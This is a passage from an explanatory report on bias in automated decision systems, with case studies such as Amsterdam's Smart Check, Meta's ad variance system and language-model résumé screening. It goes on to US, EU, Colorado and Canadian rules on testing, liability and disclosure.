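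A more serious problem is that a reduction in the gap may not hold on new data. With only 100 borrowers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for Model 2's impact ratio runs from about 0.64 to 1.13. Searching among many models makes this worse because it favours lucky results. Suppose a developer trains 20 models that would all select 50% of one group and 37.5% of the other in the long run, a ratio of 0.75. If the developer tests each model on a different sample of 100 people per group, the best will typically appear to have no gap. In use, its ratio will be about 0.75.

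Larger samples help a great deal. With 10,000 people per group, the best of the 20 would show a ratio of about 0.77. The developer should also keep some records out of both training and the search, and use them once to check the chosen model. Without this check, a critic could just as easily use hindsight to build a rule that looks fairer and more accurate on old records but fails on new applicants.

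"Equally accurate" also needs a definition. A lender usually loses more from a default than from refusing a good borrower, so two models with the same accuracy can differ in profit. In the example, at least six people in group A lose a loan they would have received under Model 1. Those refusals are no more arbitrary than Model 1's refusals of people in group B.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's experience shows how a bias correction that works on old data can fail in live use. The city developed Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of incorrect applications among them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the system with the city's cooperation and published its findings in 2025.

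The model used 15 features, none of which was an applicant's sex or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Flagged applicants could face requests for bank statements, interviews and home visits. The city trained the model on its past investigations, which may have been biased.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
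| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. On this measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

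The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and did the reverse for the other cases. On the test data, the gap by nationality almost vanished. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

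From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the earlier bias. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model mostly led to more investigations, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that merited investigation. In late November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the system.

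The model flagged too many people because more than half the cases in its training data had merited investigation, whereas staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients under the old process. A higher cut-off could have corrected this. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Reweighting balances the groups in past records but does not guarantee the same balance among new applicants.

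The evidence has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records with the journalists, so the city ran their tests itself and gave them the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, although the journalists' findings largely agreed with its internal reports. The model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

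The pilot revealed problems that tests on old data had missed, and the city acted on them. But it also exposed real applicants to unnecessary investigations. The city had tested its first model on recent applications without consequences for the applicants. A similar trial of the reweighted model might have revealed the reversal without harming anyone.

### Meta's variance reduction system

Meta continuously measured who saw each housing advertisement and used the results to correct bias while its system was running. An advertiser may target everyone in a city, but Meta's software decides which of those users see the advertisement. In 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that this software discriminated in delivering housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed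 to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

For each advertisement, the system compares a group's share of the eligible audience with its share of impressions, meaning the number of times the advertisement appears on someone's screen. Users who see more advertisements of any kind count for more in the eligible audience. The gap, which the settlement calls variance, is:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

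If men and women each make up half the eligible audience but men receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Meta would have to move 10% of all impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system reduces this gap. Each time a user could see an advertisement, Meta runs an auction. It calculates each advertisement's value by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adding a quality score. The variance system raises or lowers the bid to shift delivery towards the under-served group. It receives a numerical summary of the user, which presumably contains proxies for race and sex, but it does not receive either directly. To measure the overall gap, Meta takes sex from users'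 profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements with a variance of at most 10% or 5%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, checked the results every four months. The table compares Guidehouse's first report, from 2023, with its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions.

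| | Target, first report | Achieved | Target, May–August 2024 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and the targets rose between Guidehouse's first report and the later one. However, Guidehouse calculated these figures from totals that Meta supplied and could not independently check who had seen the advertisements.

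Imana and colleagues ran their own test by buying 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelling only one in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. They advertised other things, such as a hair product and golf, because Meta may reject housing advertisements without the label. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The system made less difference in the comparisons by sex, since the variance without it was already below 5% in 15 of 18.

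The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the average delivery of the corrected advertisements, so those advertisements may have been further from the target than they appear. But very different products reached similar audiences once the system was on, which is good evidence that it worked as intended.

Alongside this improvement, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average with Meta's system on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. For the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement in four of six comparisons. Researchers call this levelling down because it narrows a gap without helping the disadvantaged group. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that split the advertiser's budget and found that it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

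Meta could also meet the settlement's definition of success while access remained unequal. If 100 men see an advertisement once each and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have equal impressions and the variance by sex can be zero. Large and small advertisements count equally towards the targets. Imana and colleagues calculated from data on 32,867 political advertisements that Meta could exempt the largest 19%, which accounted for 79% of all impressions, and still meet the 81% target for race. They did not find that Meta had done this. Ebadolahi (2025) adds in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system covers only race and sex, not disability, national origin or combinations of characteristics.

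Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements, where its effect appears to be weaker. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, about 43–44% of the users who saw it were Black. With an employment or credit label, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without any label. The test used a single advertisement, repeated with three audiences.

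The Justice Department said in January 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The settlement's four-year term has ended unless the parties extended it, and it is unclear whether Meta still uses the variance system. A Meta page for developers from June 2026 still lists limits on targeting housing advertisements, such as a ban on choosing only one sex, but these are separate from that system.

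### Reducing bias in language models

An employer that screens résumés with a language model usually can't change the model's training data or objective, so the easiest correction is to instruct it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and still found gaps in realistic tests. In one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 points in the simple test to 11 points once the prompt described the company.

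Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta as the employer. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected that statements about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but deleting those statements made little difference. An employer can't assume that an instruction that worked with one prompt will work with another.

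Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers fed each model artificial examples that differed in race or sex, and used the difference between the groups' average activations to find the direction, u, that tracked the characteristic. They then calculated the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they changed each activation v as follows:

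v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction for race or sex. If the average is 4 for white candidates and 2 for Black candidates, the edit sets the value to the midpoint, 3, for every candidate and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The edit is the same for everyone, so nobody needs to know a candidate's race or sex to apply it.

In the four open models tested, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1 point. It also worked when candidates' names were absent but their résumés mentioned a historically Black college, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. In settings that were already unbiased, the average share of candidates accepted changed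 by at most 1.8 points.

The method requires access to the model's internals, so employers can use it on models they download, but only the developers of commercial models accessed over the internet could apply it to those. The study covered only Black and white candidates, men and women, and résumés from information technology, without detailed job descriptions.

The audit by Vohra and Ravikiran suggests that newer models may need less correction. But small changes to a prompt can create or remove a gap, so an employer should test the exact prompt it plans to use, with real job descriptions and its actual selection rate.

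## Laws that require companies to prevent biased outcomes

Developers have practical ways to reduce bias, but these take effort and sometimes cost money or make systems less accurate. Legislators have tried three ways of making companies use them. A duty to test, as in New York City's audit law, requires a company to measure bias, whatever the result. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination. Liability after harm lets a company choose its own methods, but a public agency or the people its system disadvantages can sue it.

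Suppose an employer's screening tool has an impact ratio of 0.7 and nobody has measured it. Under a duty to test, the employer is already breaking the law by not checking. Under a duty of care, it is at fault if a reasonable employer would have found and reduced the gap. Under liability after harm, it could lose a lawsuit only if a rejected applicant suspects the tool, obtains the data and proves the case.

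### How a disparate impact claim works

US law mainly holds companies liable after harm occurs. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs* in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote the steps of a claim into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. Suppose a screening tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the applicant must normally also identify the part of the hiring process that caused it. If nobody can separate the parts, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception matters when a vendor's ranking and a recruiter's choices both affect the result.

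The employer then has to prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Showing that the tool predicts its target accurately may not be enough, because a tool can be very good at finding people who resemble current staff without identifying those who do the work well.

Even if the employer proves this, the applicant can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it. For example, an expert might retrain the tool to ignore career breaks and find that it now advances 450 women, which raises the impact ratio from 0.7 to 0.9, with no loss in predicting job performance. Finding such an alternative requires the model and its data, which the employer or vendor holds, so the applicant usually has to obtain them through the court.

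Title VII limits what plaintiffs can win when discrimination is unintentional. A court can award back pay and order the employer to change the practice, but Congress allowed punitive damages and compensation for distress only in cases of intentional discrimination. An employer may therefore expect to lose little from a gap in outcomes that nobody has noticed.

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims about housing. But in 2001 it ruled that private individuals cannot bring them under Title VI, which bans race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, such as hospitals and universities. Only federal agencies can enforce disparate impact rules under that law.

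### Federal policy since 2025

Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directed federal agencies to give disparate impact rules low priority. The EEOC then instructed its staff to close all charges based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations under Title VI. In June 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel argued against disparate impact liability under Title VII.

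The effect depends on who can sue. A job applicant can still bring a claim under Title VII, which remains in force, but a patient who suspects that a hospital's software disadvantages Black people has no equivalent claim under Title VI. If the agency that funds the hospital stops enforcing the rules, nobody else can enforce them under that law.

A second order, from December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration followed it with proposals for federal legislation in March 2026, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement warning that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with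 state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

The FTC's warning depends on the unaltered output being accurate, which is doubtful when the bias comes from a badly chosen target. In the hospital software that used cost as a substitute for illness, correcting the bias showed more accurately who was sick. A lender that picks the fairer of two equally accurate models also hasn't falsified anything.

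### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known disparate impact case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday denies the allegation and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

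Mobley sued the developer and not the employers, so the court had to decide whether employment law applied to Workday. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that it could, because the law also covers an employer's agents. If employers had handed Workday the task of rejecting candidates, as Mobley alleged, Workday was acting as their agent. The same reasoning would not apply to the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applications. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue.

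In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and were not recommended by its software. Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in that period. People have to opt in to join the case. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates.

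Suing a developer can make bias easier to detect, because a single employer may have too few applicants to reveal a pattern, while the developer can have records from thousands of employers. However, more than two years passed between Mobley's first complaint and the decision on who could join his lawsuit, and the software continued to process applicants in the meantime.

### Illinois and California

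Illinois and California now also hold employers liable after their use of AI causes harm. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups in hiring, promotion or dismissal. An applicant does not have to prove intent. The law also bans the use of postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics and requires employers to tell people that they use AI, but it does not require them to test for bias.

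California's rules, in force since 1 October 2025, confirm that the state's existing employment discrimination law covers automated decision systems. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The rules do not require employers to test for bias, but when someone sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested, how recent and thorough the test was, its results, and how the employer responded.

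When companies are held liable after harm occurs, they may prefer not to test for bias, because finding a gap in outcomes creates evidence against them. California addresses this weakness by allowing the absence of a test to count against a company as well. A good test followed by a repair can help the company's defence.

### Testing duties in the EU and in Colorado insurance

The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess. These duties apply from December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The Act sets no limit on how much results may differ between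 groups, so a developer breaches the data rules by failing to do this work, and worse results for one group do not by themselves breach them.

Developers need some information about ethnicity to check a system for ethnic bias. The GDPR generally forbids organisations to process such data, as well as data on health, religion and sexual orientation. The AI Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems use these kinds of data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, keep it within their organisation, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

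The amending regulation of July 2026 extended this permission to other AI systems and to deployers, with similar safeguards. For example, software that helps a private landlord choose tenants is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the original exception did not cover it. Its developer can now test for ethnic bias if it meets the new exception's conditions. But the permission does not require anyone to test, and applicants can still decline to state their ethnicity. Developers could already test for bias by sex and age under the ordinary data protection rules, because neither was ever in the GDPR's restricted category.

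Colorado has had a stricter rule since 2021 for insurers that use algorithms or outside consumer data, such as credit histories or shopping habits. Under the rule, an insurer discriminates unfairly if this use correlates with a protected characteristic and produces a disproportionately negative outcome that goes beyond what the insurer's risks and costs justify. Insurers must maintain a programme to find and correct such effects. The detailed rules began with life insurance in 2023 and expanded to car and health insurance in October 2025.

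A 2023 draft of the testing rules for life insurers shows how regulators can define such a duty numerically. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates after allowing for legitimate factors. If they found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points, they would run further tests to find the variables responsible. This test is much clearer than a general instruction to avoid discrimination, although using estimated race can hide or exaggerate gaps.

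### Colorado's duty of care

In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive law on AI. The law, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), applied to "high-risk" systems used in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, and legal and government services. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact.

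The act also required deployers to have a risk management programme and to complete an impact assessment for each system, repeating it every year and after major changes. A company that met these requirements gained a legal presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the attorney general could try to rebut. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some requirements.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act but warned of a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In May 2025, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and several other politicians asked legislators to delay the act until January 2027, according to xAI's legal complaint (2026). The legislature instead moved the start date from February to June 2026.

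### The lawsuit and the repeal

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser to block the act. Its six claims relied on the Constitution's provisions on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. On 24 April, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

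The state did not defend the act in court. It joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, which a magistrate judge granted on 27 April. Colorado repealed the act on 14 May, about six weeks before it was due to take effect, and replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
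| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice, explanation and human review | Yes | Yes, in a revised form |
| Start date | 30 June 2026 (repealed first) | 1 January 2027 |

Colorado thus removed the duties to prevent bias and kept the duties to inform people and let them object. Insurers subject to the 2021 law are the exception, because they must still test for bias under that law, although they count as complying with the new act in their insurance business.

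Colorado's 2026 act applies whenever a system's output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome. This is broader than New York City's "substantially assist" test. But the act excludes advertising, so it would not cover a system like Meta's.

The new act also clarifies that people can sue both developers and deployers under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide the blame according to each company's fault. A developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to. If a contract makes a customer, such as an employer, pay for discrimination that was the developer's own fault, that term is generally void.

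Enforcement of the new duties will probably be modest. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Where the Colorado case stands

The lawsuit is still open. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*, last updated on 16 November 2026, shows no ruling on the constitutional claims and no request from xAI for an injunction. Under the April order, xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. If the attorney general adopts them on the last permitted day, 1 January 2027, xAI will have until 29 January.

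The order also bars the attorney general from acting on any violation of the replacement act that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. On its face, this protects every company, not only xAI. The new act will take effect on 1 January, but unless the court changes its order, the state will not be able to punish violations from the first weeks or perhaps months.

The rules were still in draft at the public hearing on 26 October. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules, while business groups wanted narrower ones and more time. A new attorney general will be responsible for enforcing the rules, since Jena Griswold won the November election for the post, as Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports.

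xAI has less to object to than before. The new act does not require a company to prevent disparate impact, and it excludes chatbots that nobody markets or intends for important decisions about people, provided that their terms of use forbid it. xAI could probably keep its chatbot Grok outside the act by adopting such terms. Federal officials were slower to adjust. In July 2026, a federal proposal still named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

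### The case against a duty to prevent bias

The main constitutional objection to requiring companies to prevent biased outcomes is that it leads them to treat people differently by race or sex. The US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause strictly limits laws that do this. In its complaint, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's 2024 act violated the clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. It argued that some gaps between groups are inevitable, so companies that feared liability would adjust their systems until the groups matched, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

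This argument is strong against a separate cut-off for each group, which federal law already forbids in employment tests. It is weaker against changing a target or dropping a feature for everyone, because each applicant then faces the same rule. The 2024 act also covered only unlawful differences, not every gap between groups. The Supreme Court has long left open whether disparate impact liability is constitutional.

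The Justice Department also objected to an exemption for systems that companies use to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", arguing that it permitted discrimination in favour of some groups. However, the exemption only limited the 2024 act and could not override federal employment law. Colorado could have deleted the exemption and kept the duty of care.

xAI's free speech argument is that building a model is an "expressive act". As JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* explains, the company said that the act would force it to change its training data and instructions to match the state's views. This is more plausible for a chatbot that discusses politics than for a tool that scores tenants. A landlord's decision to refuse a tenant is not protected speech simply because a computer recommended it.

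A more practical problem is that "reasonable care" does not tell a developer which of the conflicting measures of bias to use. A developer might equalise false positive rates and then face a complaint about selection rates. Defenders can reply that courts have applied the standard to doctors and drivers for generations, and that the act's list of steps gave companies a way to show compliance. But doctors can look to established professional standards, which AI developers mostly lack. Rules for a single sector can be more precise, as the draft for insurers was. Zuiderveen Borgesius recommended sector-specific rules because different values are at stake in different fields.

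Companies also object to the cost. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Jordan Crenshaw (2026) said in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had published no numerical estimate of what its new rules would cost businesses. He asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published. These objections are to the narrower 2026 act, so the dispute about costs continued even after the duty of care was removed. Without an estimate, it is hard to judge whether the burden is excessive.

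Finally, critics fear that these laws encourage quotas. An employer can't be sure that a court will accept its business justification, so balancing its selection rates across groups may seem safer than defending a good test. Employers' efforts to stay above the four-fifths threshold show that this incentive exists. The Supreme Court shared the concern in its 2015 housing decision and required claimants to show that a specific policy causes the gap between groups. A law can reduce the pressure further by protecting companies that searched seriously for alternatives, even if some gap remains.

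### The case for such a duty

Most bias in automated systems is unintended, so a law that punishes only deliberate discrimination would miss most of it. Rejected applicants can rarely tell that a system was biased against them.

The company is in a much better position to prevent the harm because it chooses the target, the data and the cut-off, and can compare models before anyone applies. A court can compensate some applicants years later, but it can't give them the years they would have spent in the job.

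Without a legal duty to prevent bias, companies have weak incentives to look for it, since testing costs money and can produce evidence against them. A duty of care strengthens those incentives because a company cannot use ignorance as a defence if a reasonable company would have tested for bias.

These are good reasons for requiring more than liability after harm, but there is no direct evidence that a general duty of care works. Colorado repealed its act before anyone had to comply. A duty to test, combined with a rule like California's that makes the company's response relevant in court, would avoid some of the constitutional and practical objections. This would improve companies' incentives without requiring equal results, but it would need better tests than many of those published in New York.

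### The levelling-down objection

A company can close a gap in outcomes between groups by making the better-off group worse off. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.67. It could raise the ratio to 0.8 by approving eight more people from group B or by refusing ten more from group A, though the refusals would help nobody. Under a law based only on the ratio, the two changes would count as equally good.

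If equality is valuable in itself, then something improves when sighted people lose their sight, even though no blind person benefits. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Many people find that implication absurd and conclude that what matters is helping those who are worse off. Levelling down also happens in practice, as it did in some tests of Meta's variance system.

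The objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed. If an employer will interview ten people regardless, a place that one group loses goes to someone in another group. The objection matters more for loans, advertisements and medical care, where a company can reduce the total it provides.

US disparate impact law discourages the crudest forms of levelling down. A less discriminatory alternative must serve the company's purpose, and a lender that refuses reliable borrowers defeats its own purpose and loses their interest payments. This protection is weaker when a regulator sets a numerical target and someone other than the company bears the cost, as Meta's advertisers did.

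Some people reply that levelling down can be justified as a temporary measure. If a face recognition system works well only for white people, withdrawing it puts pressure on the developer to fix it and prevents harm from errors in the meantime. These are reasons to withdraw a harmful product, but they do not show that equal deprivation is good. In the 1960s, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. The Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971 because the city had denied the pools to everyone, but Black residents still had no public pool to use.

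A law can require companies to report each group's selection and error rates as well as the gap between groups. It could then count a correction as an improvement only if the disadvantaged group's own rates get better, so that companies aren't rewarded for closing the gap just by making the other group's rates worse. To check this, an auditor should run the old and new models on the same applicants, because a change in who applies can also raise or lower a group's rates.

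## Public notices, registers and impact assessments

Colorado repealed the duty to prevent biased outcomes but kept the duty to tell people about automated decisions. A company that only has to disclose a system can leave it unchanged. Disclosure improves decisions only if someone reads the information, understands it and has the power to act on it, and that power differs greatly between readers.

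| Audience | What it can do with the information |
|---|---|
| People about to be assessed | Opt out if the law allows it, ask for an accommodation, or apply elsewhere |
| Deployers | Test the system, avoid unsuitable uses, or buy another product |
| Regulators and courts | Demand records, impose penalties, or stop the system |
| The public, including journalists and researchers | Discover systems, request documents, and put pressure on officials |

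A short notice can warn a job applicant, who would have no use for a hundred pages of test results, but a regulator needs those results.

### Notices before use

From 1 January 2027, many organisations in California and Colorado will have to tell people before using automated systems for important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the two states require very different notices. A California business must give its notice by the time it collects the personal information it plans to use. It must list the kinds of information that affect the output and disclose whether the output is the only factor in the decision, what role any human plays, and how it will decide about people who opt out. In Colorado, a deployer only has to state clearly that it uses such a system and how people can find out more, which it can do in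 a prominent public notice.

California's rules cover fewer systems than Colorado's act. They exempt most small businesses, and they apply only when a system decides without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado's act does not exempt small organisations, and it covers systems that assist a decision if the output plays more than a minor part. An employer whose recruiters properly review every score would therefore have to give applicants a brief notice in Colorado but not in California.

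California's notice is more useful when it comes with a choice. Businesses must generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. They need not do so for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, provided it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Applicants assessed by such a tool may get a detailed description of the process without being able to opt out of it.

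People also ignore notices. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that promised the company their first-born child. Someone who needs a job has even less reason to study a notice that offers no alternative. Colorado's notices will probably be easier to ignore because they will accompany so many decisions, and few applicants may finish reading California's. Putting the available choice first and the technical details behind a link would help with both problems.

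### Documents for deployers

Deployers need much more information than a notice gives, because they run the system and are responsible for its results. Barcelona's employment agency, for example, could not properly test the ranking it used because the developer had not shared the matching logic.

Colorado's 2026 act requires developers to give deployers documentation. The Colorado Department of Law detailed the contents in an August 2026 draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. A developer must describe the decisions its system is and is not suitable for, its known risks and limitations, and the kinds of data used to train it. The developer should also explain how to monitor the system and identify the main factors behind an output. A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model must try to obtain that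 firm's documents and pass them on to its customers.

Deployers can act on this information immediately by refusing to buy the system. But the draft does not list selection rates or error rates among the required contents. A developer that has found a gap between groups would presumably have to report it as a known risk, but one that has never tested its system would have no gap to report. A careful employer should therefore ask for test results before signing a contract.

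### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Before using a system, an organisation can complete an impact assessment, which is a structured examination of how the system could affect people. Canada requires one for federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or businesses. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes clear that the requirement includes systems that only assist an official.

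Under the Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the department responsible for a system answers 65 questions about risk. Each answer earns points, and more points mean more risk. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page lists the maximum points for each area.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
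| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and privacy measures. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels applies, and that level determines the department's duties. The duties below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

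| Level | Score | Outside expert review | Public notice | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | Software may decide |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | Software may decide |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and published documentation | A human must decide |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and published documentation | A human must decide |

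A system with a risk score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum, falls into Level III, so a human must make the final decision. If the department also scores at least 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, the risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%. The system is then at Level II and may decide without a human. Good answers about safeguards can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision, which is the most important safeguard.

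One published assessment covers employment insurance software that identifies claims where a recalculation would change nothing. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show a risk score of 30 and a safeguards score of 29. On the current scale these are 18% and 38%, so the department gets no deduction, but the system is still at Level I. If a claimant asks about their file, officers do the recalculation. However, Level I requires no notice, so a claimant may not know there is a reason to ask.

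Adding up points can also understate a serious risk. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need about 25 more from other areas to reach Level III. Departments are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so not knowing reduces the measured risk. A better rule would give unknown answers the highest score until the department finds out.

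Outsiders can catch such mistakes only if they can read the assessment. The directive requires departments to publish it before using the system. Early on, the Treasury Board itself had filed the only assessment, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 as of August 2024. Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that only some of the required assessments are on the public portal. Even so, Canada's approach has an advantage over a simple notice, because officials must answer specific questions before launch and take on new duties if the score is high.

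### How complete public registers are

A public register lists the automated systems that a government uses. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records from national and international lists. The table combines three of its counts from mid-2026 with the latest counts for Canada and New York City.

| Register | Entries |
|---|---|
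| United States, federal | 3,611 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 |
| Canada, federal | 409 |
| United Kingdom | 133 |
| New York City | 86 |

These numbers do not show which government uses the most AI, because the registers have different rules for what to include. They also collect different information. Nearly all have fields for a description and the responsible organisation, but only the US form has a field for how to appeal, and only the Dutch and US forms cover risks. The US form is the most detailed, but agencies filled in only 55% of its fields on average.

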